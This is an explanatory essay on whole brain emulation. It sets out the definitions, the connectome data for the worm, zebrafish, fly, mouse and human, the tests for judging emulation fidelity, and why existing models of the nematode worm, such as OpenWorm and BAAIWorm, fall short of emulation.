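# Worm, Zebrafish, Fly and Mouse Emulation as Signposts for Human Brain Emulation

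## What brain emulation requires and why small animals serve as signposts

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the model behaves as the original would and for the same internal reasons. No one has done this for a human. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece of it that anyone has mapped down to single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, is roughly a cubic millimeter. Forecasters therefore have very little to extrapolate from. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, wrote in *How far are we from human brain simulation* that a working digital copy of some small animal's brain could be only several years away, while human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". The small-animal estimate can be checked fairly soon,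 but the human one is too vague to give much of a date.

Forecasters have therefore turned to smaller brains that pose the same problem at a manageable size. Four animals get most of the attention: the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimeter long; the larval zebrafish, whose brain is transparent; the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*; and the mouse. If the methods work at all, they should work on these animals first, and the pace of that progress should be some evidence about the human case, though how much depends on what emulation requires.

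### Emulation and simulation

The usual definitions come from Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of another program or machine. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those results, at some chosen level of description.

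They also gave a formal version. Suppose a system with inputs I has a state that updates by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, update rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states, so a match that comes only from a well-chosen G is not enough.

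Read strictly, this rules out emulating any brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the original and its emulation diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains work despite being noisy, so the behavior of a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. An emulated mouse has to stay within the range of things the real mouse could have done, but it can turn left at a different moment.

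*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. Similarly, a virtual worm can crawl convincingly even if its crawling isn't produced by neurons that work like a real worm's.

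How much detail a brain emulation needs is a large open question. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. Most workshop participants favored levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through the electrical behavior of each neuron's separate compartments, to the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Choosing a level assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level, finer detail stops mattering to what happens above it, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. If brains have no such level, they wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Argument alone will not settle whether such a level exists, but experiments on a small brain might.

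### Recording, mapping and modeling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model. In any one animal, recording has to come before mapping, because mapping destroys the brain.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal is alive. Calcium imaging, which has the widest coverage, uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active, and a microscope films thousands of neurons at once. This imaging is slow, often between 1 and 30 frames a second, and misses individual electrical spikes in many neurons. Electrodes detect spikes with millisecond precision but sample only hundreds to a few thousand cells. Researchers can also use optogenetics to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off, and watch how the others respond. These perturbation experiments matter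 because passive recording often cannot show whether two neurons that are active together drive each other or both follow a third.

To map a brain, technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next. People then correct places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The finished map is called a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Proofreading is still a bottleneck, though, especially for the large, intricately branched neurons of mammals.

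In the third stage, modelers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the connectome, and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. The equations may be as simple as a leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold, or detailed enough to track individual types of ion channel. Modelers can then test the model against recordings they didn't use to fit it, or connect it to a simulated body and observe its behavior. If the results don't match, they return to the laboratory to make the missing measurements.

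The 2008 report divided emulation into three slightly different steps: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the simulation. It had no separate step for recording from the living animal, and Sandberg and Bostrom listed how much of a neuron's function could be deduced from its image as a main uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues still call that problem unsolved. It is more pressing for larger brains, because light scatters in tissue and no foreseeable microscope will record the activity of every neuron in a mouse. Emulating large brains will therefore require a structure-to-function mapping, a method for inferring how neurons behave from their wiring, shape and molecules. It makes sense to learn this mapping in an animal small enough for researchers to measure both structure and function.

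### What a connectome contains and what it omits

A connectome lists the neurons in a nervous system, which of them connect to which, and by how many synapses. This makes it a very useful constraint on models. In the fruit fly's brain, only about 0.01 percent of neuron pairs share a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Pospisil and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use this sparsity to plan perturbation experiments. The fly's 140,000 neurons have some 20 billion possible one-way influences on each other, and the connectome narrows these to about 2 million. This reduction is valid only if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other.

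What a wiring diagram leaves out matters just as much to a modeler. An electron microscope image shows that a synapse exists and roughly how large it is, but it shows little about the receptors there, so modelers have to guess the connection's strength, and many models use the number of synapses as a stand-in. The wiring also doesn't show a neuron's own properties, such as how readily it fires or whether it is active without any input. Determining whether a connection excites or inhibits takes extra work. For the fly, the Princeton-based project FlyWire assigns a dominant neurotransmitter to most neurons. For the larval zebrafish, *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) reports the molecular identities of more than 40,000 neurons, obtained by photographing fluorescent labels for excitatory and inhibitory cells in the same brain that was later sliced.

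Some signals bypass the chemical synapse. Connectomes often omit gap junctions, which join neurons electrically. Neuropeptides and other modulators can spread beyond the synapse and change how whole circuits respond. The zebrafish brain has more than 100 neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors to observe the activity of very few. A connectome also records only one moment in one animal's life and doesn't show the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken or disappear. Because mapping destroys the brain, researchers can't map the same brain before and after an animal learns something.

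Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this when they made a "complete inventory" of a nervous system one of their milestones. Their example was the worm, whose connectome had been available since 1986. The inventory would also have to include the electrical behavior of the worm's cells and synapses.

### Four animals and the human brain

The table below is based on the final text of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. MxSchons, the firm that coordinated the survey, dates it to January 2026. Two rows need correcting to reflect later work.

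The first is the fly, for which the survey counted two finished maps, one of a female brain by FlyWire, with 139,255 proofread neurons, and one of a male's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the male map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports a total of 166,000 neurons. A third map, BANC, covers the brain and nerve cord of a single female, and Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes it as a complete central nervous system connectome.

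The second is the zebrafish, for which the survey's figure of 100,000 neurons looks low. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, gives about 140,000 for its draft connectome of a six-day-old larva, which needs about 35 person-years of proofreading. The 2025 zebrafish dataset has more than 180,000 cell bodies, but it includes the front of the spinal cord and comes from a seven-day-old fish.

| Species | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | State of the connectome |
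|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm, adult | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | Complete; about ten datasets from individual worms |
| Zebrafish, larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | 0.08 | Whole-brain draft; no confirmed finished release |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000; 166,000 with nerve cord | 0.04 | Complete for one female brain and for the brain and nerve cord of one male and one female |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with proofreading of only a small fraction of its neurons |
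| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

The steps between the animals are uneven. The neuron count rises about 500-fold from worm to fly, another 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Brain volume grows faster. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the mouse brain at 10,000 times the size of the fly's and the human brain at 30 million times the size of the fly's. Microscopes have to image volume, while a simple model's demands depend more on the number of neurons and synapses. The jump from fly to mouse is therefore much harder for scanning than for modeling. The zebrafish and the fly are close enough in size that neither is a step up from the other. The fish is useful as a vertebrate with a see-through brain, while the fly offers finished maps and a richer set of adult behaviors.

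### How animals became signposts

Sandberg and Bostrom worried that it is easy to make vague claims about a technology that exists only in theory. As a remedy, they adopted what the writer Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design": anyone who proposes such a technology should list the assumptions that haven't been tested in a laboratory and a series of experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Szabo thought nobody should base an important decision on a proposal that lacks these.

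Small animals supply many of those experiments. The 2008 roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods on partial scans and settle how much detail a model needs. The second begins once an automated pipeline can turn a tissue sample into a running model, which researchers then apply to increasingly complex brains. The first whole animal emulated would have a fixed nervous system, as the worm does, although Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that this step might be unnecessary. Next would come a snail or an insect that can learn. Researchers would train it before scanning, then check whether the emulation remembered the training. A mouse or rat would test whether the approach can handle mammalian anatomy, and a larger mammal would test how well individuality, memory and skills survive. The roadmap's sequence includes no fish, and the zebrafish was added later.

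The chapter on validation describes another use for small brains. Researchers would run the same brain at several levels of detail to see where a coarser model begins to go wrong, and so learn what they could safely leave out when scanning a larger one. Zanichelli and colleagues make much the same case today. In their executive summary, which *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reprints, they call faithful emulation of small brains "the necessary first step" toward larger ones. "Necessary" is a judgment about strategy here, since a mouse could in principle come first, but a team that skipped the smaller brains would have no easy way to discover which details matter.

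Some small animals are more useful than others. Sandberg and Bostrom advised considering how much is already known about an animal and how many researchers study it. They noted that the worm still lacked detailed electrical measurements, probably because its neurons are hard to probe. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, faces a similar difficulty with the tiny wasp *Megaphragma*, because studying the molecular side of its brain would require new genetic tools.

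Animal emulations are also useful for forecasting. Computers improve under commercial pressure regardless of interest in brain emulation, so their progress is comparatively easy to extrapolate. Large-scale scanning and scan interpretation had few researchers and weak funding in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged these areas the hardest to forecast. They still expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely constraints. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* now identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, trends in computing power track only one of the inputs, and not the scarcest, whereas a working animal emulation would require all of them together.

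Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, applied this idea in 2011, using the worm to judge how close human emulation was and making a forecast that others later disputed. Sandberg and Bostrom saw animals mainly as test beds for people building emulations, but Kaufman treated the worm as evidence for outside observers, who can learn as much from a failure as from a success. The worm suited this purpose well because it had only about 300 neurons and its wiring diagram was already 25 years old, so a failure to emulate it could not be blamed on the size of its brain or the lack of a map.

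## How to tell whether an animal has been emulated

Whether anyone has emulated an animal depends on which test one applies. In 2014 the news site Science Alert reported that an international team had uploaded a roundworm's mind onto a computer. The team, from the OpenWorm project, had built a robot based on the worm that could do some of what a worm does. In a post titled *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman accepted that the robot worked but argued that uploading an animal should require much more, and proposed an experiment that would come closer to showing that a worm had been uploaded.

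There is still no standard test. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) found no agreed set of tests for either the activity of a simulated brain or its behavior. Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. The table below lists six possible tests from weakest to strongest, each with an example of something that could pass it without being an emulation of a particular animal.

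| Test | What the model has to do | What could pass and still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| One behavior | Crawl, feed or groom as the animal does | A controller that programmers tuned for that behavior |
| Held-out neural activity | Predict recordings that the modelers did not use for fitting | A statistical model of which neurons tend to be active together |
| Unseen perturbations | Predict what follows when researchers stimulate or silence neurons in new ways | A model with the right influences between neurons but no ability to learn |
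| Full behavioral repertoire | Do everything the species normally does, in the right circumstances | A very good imitation trained on films of the animal |
| Learning | Change with experience as the animal would | A generic newborn with no particular animal's past |
| One individual's memories | Respond as one animal would because of what that animal learned | A model that recovers a few memories and loses the rest |

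The order is approximate, partly because the behavioral tests in the lower half are stronger only for a model that has also passed the neural tests. A large enough network trained to imitate flies might reproduce most of their behavior without containing anything that corresponds to a fly's neurons.

### Behavior, activity and perturbations

Reproducing one behavior is the easiest test, since a mere simulation can pass it. Watching a virtual worm crawl for longer won't show whether it works like a real one. A more useful test is to run the model in conditions its designers never adjusted it for. Linssen and Koene expect a model of the underlying mechanism to do better in those conditions than a purely statistical one.

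Held-out neural activity is easier or harder to predict depending on which recordings the modelers set aside. The last minutes of a session are usually much like the first, so they are easier to predict than the response to a new stimulus or the activity of a different animal. Calcium signals also change slowly, so a forecast of no change can look accurate over short intervals. A model's score means little until it is compared with the score of such a forecast.

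No single number measures how well the activity of two brains agrees. Possible measures include firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations among neurons and responses to stimuli. Some mismatches come from the way a simulation is run, and Linssen and Koene note that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even the best recordings cover only about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish's brain and roughly half of the worm's neurons. Comparing activity would therefore not directly reveal a worm model's errors in the other half.

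A wrong model is less likely to predict the effect of a perturbation by accident. If neuron A drives neuron B in one model, while both follow a third neuron in another, researchers can rule out one of the models by silencing A in the animal and seeing whether B goes quiet. The test is fair only if modelers commit to a prediction before they see the result, and if a model fitted to some perturbations is tested on others. In its executive summary, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls for evaluations that combine perturbation responses with activity prediction and embodied behavior (behavior in a simulated or robotic body), but does not include learning or memory in that list.

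### The minimal brain emulation

One can also judge a model by what it contains. Zanichelli and colleagues use scales for connectivity, the share of neurons included, cell types, neuron detail, time resolution, plasticity (how synapses and neurons change with experience) and neuromodulation (chemical signaling that alters how circuits respond). A model can be detailed on one scale and crude on another: it might include every neuron in a fly's brain but treat them all as identical apart from their connections.

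Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, a "minimal brain emulation" must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent the diversity of cell types and run at the timescale of neuronal spiking. Its neuron models must be at least as detailed as point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without separate branches. The timescale requirement doesn't quite fit the worm, since few of its neurons seem to spike, but in practice it means the model must be fast enough to follow electrical signals.

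A minimal brain emulation doesn't need plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model with frozen synapses can qualify, although it could not pass a learning test that depends on changing them. Meeting the minimum requirements doesn't show that a model is accurate. A fly model could meet all of them and still produce a fly that cannot walk. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness, or how closely a model's predictions match the animal, as a separate quantity, and regard the minimum as what a model must meet to be a candidate.

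The September 2025 version of their report set the threshold for a whole-brain recording at more than 90 percent of neurons. The latest version defines "whole brain" as at least 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume, and that is the definition to use. It would still let a model omit about 15 neurons in the worm, 7,000 in the fly or 3.5 million in the mouse. The percentage is also the same whichever neurons are missing, but losing 15 important ones of the worm's roughly 300 could abolish a behavior.

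The survey team used a broader scheme for existing models, scoring each from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were absent from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which covers 12 landmark simulations, reports that the models generally represent connectivity well, but that there has been limited validation of whether they behave like the animal. The models are strongest where connectomes supply the data.

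### Why many models fit the same data

Matching outputs is weak evidence of emulation because neurons with different properties can respond identically. Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of its input synapse, *w*, times its excitability, *g*. In one animal, *w* is 4 and *g* is 1/4. In another, *w* is 1/4 and *g* is 4. The product is 1 in both, so no recording of the neurons' normal output could tell them apart.

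Now suppose a drug adds 1 to the strength of the synapse. The first neuron's response rises from 1 to 1.25, but the second's rises from 1 to 5. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same difficulty in circuits that generate rhythms. Neurons with very different internal settings can behave alike in isolation but respond variably and unpredictably to the same perturbation. This is largely why perturbations make a better test than ordinary activity.

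Averaging the two animals in this example produces a model that doesn't work. The mean is 2.125 for both *w* and *g*, and their product is about 4.5, so the average neuron responds four and a half times too strongly, even though both animals worked properly. Averaging would work if the sum of *w* and *g* had to stay constant, but it fails when the settings that work lie along a curve, because the midpoint between two points on a curve is usually off it. The risk is greatest when modelers take synaptic strengths from one group of animals and excitability from another, because they never see which values occur together.

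In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), artificial networks solved the same task with different internal structures, even though their training was identical in every stated respect, including the measure of error. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions about mechanism from a single training run.

A connectome rules out many of these possibilities but far from all, because it doesn't specify synaptic strengths or excitability. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained 50 versions of a model of the fly's visual system, all with the same wiring diagram. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, notes that in two clusters of these models, T4c, a type of motion-detecting neuron, prefers opposite directions of movement. At least one cluster must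 have the direction wrong, but their average errors on the training task were so close (5.297 and 5.316) that they barely help identify which.

Liu also built a model of the mushroom body, the fly's center for odor learning, from real synapse counts. The model had to learn 60 odors in sequence and remember which were good and which were bad. Liu compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled the identities of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odors. The real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 higher when Liu tuned the unmeasured properties separately for each wiring, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only properties consistent with independent measurements. The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44 percent, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Liu attributes the failure to the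 model rather than the fly's wiring, which seems right, since flies do learn odors. A modeler who checked only the learning score could have chosen a setting that worked without discovering that the wrong cells were active.

Adding neural recordings should help. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes theoretical work showing that a connectome alone often leaves many possible patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which one is correct. This is plausible because a connectome could greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Three hundred neurons have about 90,000 possible one-way connections. If the wiring diagram supplied the relative strength of every connection, leaving only an excitability and a threshold unknown for each neuron, there would be 600 unknowns. Recording a neuron also gives information about the unrecorded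 neurons that feed into it.

This is encouraging for larger animals, in which researchers will only ever record a fraction of the cells. But it assumes that the wiring is accurate and that the equations have roughly the right form. If synapses have several independent properties, or if neuropeptides carry much of the signal, there are more unknowns than the simple count includes. *FlyHack* (2026), a set of stress tests on the fly visual models, concludes that a connectome makes rival explanations specific enough for researchers to intervene on and compare, but does not single out one mechanism.

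### Emulating a species or an individual

Sandberg and Bostrom set out increasingly demanding success criteria in 2008. A complete scan, a parts list and a database that combines them are useful milestones but don't count as emulations. The first level that does is a "functional" brain emulation, which produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep. A "species generic" emulation produces the species' full range of behavior and can learn as members of the species do. An "individual" emulation's activity resembles that of one particular brain more than that of any other, and it retains most of that brain's memories and skills. They add that someone who knew the original animal should be able to recognize the emulation.

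The individual standard can't be applied if two worms differ no more than one worm does from day to day, because there is then no individual pattern for a model to match. An emulation also fails the standard if it performs better than the original. Linssen and Koene give the example of a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should also have dyslexia. By the same logic, an emulation of a slow-learning mouse should learn slowly.

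An experiment Kaufman proposed in 2014 would test whether simulated worms reproduce what the physical worms had learned. Worms can learn to seek out a temperature they associate with food. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* infers that they must be changing the strengths of existing connections. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, then scan and simulate both groups. If the simulated worms responded as the physical ones had, the post concludes, "that would be good progress". Researchers would also need to show that the simulated worms could learn in a similar way.

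Suppose training makes ten worms approach an odor and another ten avoid it. A generic model with fixed connection weights would respond the same way every time, so it could match at most ten of them. Adding details common to all worms wouldn't help, and neither would further training, since the model's weights never change. Models built from scans of individual worms could do better, but only if the scans captured whatever had changed during training and the modelers knew how to predict behavior from it. Random guessing would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts.

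The modelers in this experiment should not know which training each worm received. The groups should also be alike in other respects. If one group had gone hungry during training, for example, signs of starvation in the scans could reveal which worms belonged to it. A program might also learn to tell the two groups' scans apart without emulating anything. To rule that out, the team would have to settle its rules for turning scans into models before seeing any of the trained worms. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, since the memory might be missing from the scan or present in a form that nobody could read.

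Even a perfect score would show only which of two lessons each worm had learned, which is one bit of information. That is much less than most of an animal's memories, but it would be direct evidence that scanning can preserve a memory and that modelers can recover it. Foresight Institute's *Workshop presentation group 6 part 2 minimum emulation* (2023) suggests rotifers and tardigrades, microscopic animals with fewer neurons than the worm, as subjects that might make such an experiment easier. One of the workshop group's criteria was how easily researchers could give the animal a memory.

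Emulating a particular individual also requires a map whose errors are smaller than the differences between individuals. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compares the wiring of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, using four flies and alternative reconstructions of the same flies. Using a different program to detect synapses in one fly changed its measured wiring by 78 to 83 percent of the smallest difference between any two flies. Much of the apparent individuality in this circuit could therefore come from the software.

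Yad and Nabila then trained networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading, with errors of only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. When they moved a network's settings onto another fly's wiring, the median error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, where 90 is chance. Much of this increase reflects the fragility of the trained networks, since changing all the weights by just 1 percent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks trained with noise were more robust and gave a better comparison. After the researchers refitted about 30 settings, these networks had a median error of 57 degrees on a different fly's wiring and 61 degrees with a different synapse detector on the same fly, so changing the detector did about as much damage as changing the fly. Real flies keep their bearings despite differences in wiring, which suggests that their circuits either tune themselves or tolerate errors that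 break these models.

### The case for generic models

Even so, a generic model could still be a major milestone. Lappalainen and colleagues did not reproduce any particular fly's memories, but *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks of this kind accurately predict neural responses across dozens of experimental conditions with only a handful of free parameters. If wiring from a few flies can predict recordings from others, individual differences can't matter much for those responses. Researchers studying how flies see motion, or how a drug affects a typical mouse, also have little use for one animal's memories.

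Generic models also matter for forecasting. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides emulation into two largely independent problems. The first is scanning, which means reading out the state of a particular brain, including its connections and their strengths. The second, which the essay calls functionalization, is roughly the step from that information to a working model. A generic model that predicts well is evidence of progress on functionalization even if nobody has scanned an individual in enough detail. By this reasoning, a fly emulation can count as partial progress before anyone recovers a fly's memories.

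The argument is strongest for a generic model that predicts the effects of perturbations its makers have never seen, because a model can predict ordinary activity well and still have some of the mechanism wrong, as the disagreement over T4c shows. It is weaker as evidence about uploading people, because a person who hoped to survive by being uploaded would need to keep their own memories. A few emulated worms that remembered their training would be better evidence about uploading than an excellent model of the average fly.

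## Why the nematode worm has not been emulated

The adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a map of the roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions that connect them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware has enough memory and speed to simulate a network of this size, so computing power is not an obstacle. But forty years after the map appeared, the field still does not accept any model of the worm as an emulation.

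The map also had problems. White's group pieced it together from five animals, one of them a larva and one a male. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues reported that the published wiring diagrams were still neither accurate nor complete. They assembled a consistent version from White's material and new micrographs, and other groups have since mapped several more worms.

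Better wiring diagrams have not been enough because they don't give the strength and timing of the connections or the properties of the neurons, as *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) points out. Each worm model has had to get these values from somewhere, and much of the difference between the models is in how they got them.

### Early models

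In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University published Virtual C. elegans, one of the first serious attempts to emulate the worm. They knew the wiring of the worm's motor control circuits but not the electrical characteristics of the connections, so they used machine learning to search for values that would make the virtual worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one does. It did respond, but the neuroscientist Michael Skuhersky noted in Asterisk magazine in 2025 that it could do little else. The values the search found also needn't resemble a real worm's.

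OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that began in 2011, was much more ambitious. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, wrote that it aimed to understand how the worm's behavior emerges from its physiology. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the team connected c302, a framework for modeling the neurons, to Sibernetic, a model of the body moving through fluid or gel. Users can run the neurons as simple integrate-and-fire units or in enough detail to include individual ion channels, the pores that carry electric current across a neuron's membrane. The team had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's channels, so it estimated the others from related channels in other animals.

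The virtual worm crawls, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't sense the results of its own movements. It doesn't follow smells, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. Haspel and colleagues praise OpenWorm as a large step in the right direction but say it was limited all along by a lack of experiments designed to supply a simulation with data.

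David Dalrymple ran Nemaload at MIT in the same period. He planned to use optogenetics, then a new technique, to perturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times, and then build a model from the responses. He abandoned the project in 2012. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the limits of both projects to immature tools, especially for tracking individual neurons in an animal that constantly bends. The current proposals closely resemble Nemaload's basic plan.

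### BAAIWorm

The most complete worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues review is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It combines a detailed neural network, a soft body and a simulated environment. In *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, where Ma works, describes the network as covering the entire 302-neuron system. But Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in the model, about 45 percent of the total, and list expanding it to the full network among the remaining challenges.

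The model splits each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimeter long. Each compartment has its own voltage, so the model can represent a signal that weakens as it travels along a branch, which a model that treats each neuron as a single point can't do. The neurons have 14 types of ion channel between them. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neuron models against patch-clamp recordings, in which an experimenter attaches a fine glass electrode to a single cell. The five included sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. They based the properties of the other 131 neurons on each neuron's functional group.

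Zhao and colleagues took the pattern of connections from the connectome but had to fit the connections' strengths, adjusting the model until the correlations between its neurons resembled those in calcium recordings of real worms. They didn't strictly require each synapse to excite or inhibit as its neurotransmitter would suggest, so the fit may have given some synapses the wrong sign. The fitted model's mean squared error on the correlations was 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a loose match, given that the model was fitted to these correlations. Correlations also don't show which neuron drives which.

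The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and simplified fluid mechanics let it run in real time at 30 frames a second. Unlike OpenWorm's model, this one runs in a closed loop. The concentration of food around the worm affects its sensory neurons, the network activates the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the worm senses next. In this loop, the model reproduces the zigzag path real worms take toward food.

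Zhao and colleagues also removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model. Each change disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement, so the crawling depends on the network and not just on the body's mechanics. Silencing the same neuron in the model and in a real worm would be a more informative test.

BAAIWorm is fitted before the virtual worm starts to move, and neither account of the model mentions a rule for later changing its connections with experience. It contains no neuropeptides, and its sensory input is simplified. It therefore passes only the weakest test of emulation, reproducing one behavior. It also covers far too few neurons to qualify as a minimal brain emulation. It is still an advance on OpenWorm, because its nervous system steers a body and reacts to the consequences.

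A later model, modWorm, described in the full paper *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025), includes the complete connectome and uses interchangeable modules for the neurons, muscles and body. The model crawls forward and backward when the user stimulates the appropriate neurons, and well-timed stimuli make it turn or avoid an obstacle. It covers more of the connectome than BAAIWorm but models each neuron in less detail. Neither kind of model can be much better than its assumptions about how signals pass between neurons, and researchers have now tested those assumptions directly.

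### How signals travel through a real worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They used a strain called TWISP, whose neurons carry a light-sensitive protein for activating them, a calcium indicator for recording them, and colored labels that let researchers identify each one by name. A focused laser stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, or as many as 9,000 stimulations across 113 worms.

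The experiment covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through other neurons. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, passed this strict test. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test.

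The results partly agreed with the wiring diagram. Two neurons were more likely to be functionally connected if they shared a synapse, and the likelihood fell as the path between them grew longer. But a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly when almost no response was predicted from the wiring. For example, in *TWISP*, the paper that introduced the strain, stimulating the neuron AIYL produced large responses in the two AIM neurons, although there are no known direct synapses from AIY to AIM.

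A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so a fair comparison has to include indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model that estimated the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression, then simulated how a stimulus would spread along every path. Its predictions of response size had an R² below 0, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average every time. They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements instead, allowing only connections that appear in the connectome. The agreement improved but was still poor.

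One explanation is that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other chemicals from sacs called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release the vesicles' contents. The mutants had fewer functional connections than normal worms, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

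The clearest case is a neuron named RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the wiring predicted would not respond. In the mutants these responses were weaker or absent, and all three types carry receptors for peptides that RID makes. Randi and colleagues also found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. These signals traveled about as fast as the others, so a modeler can't treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence and add them later.

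Extrasynaptic signals can't explain the whole mismatch, because the agreement was poor even in the mutants. The model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond could also be wrong, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. The worms were also slower than normal even before the researchers immobilized them for imaging, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters a second rather than 0.15. Some connections may work only when a worm is moving, hungry or in some other state that the experiment didn't include.

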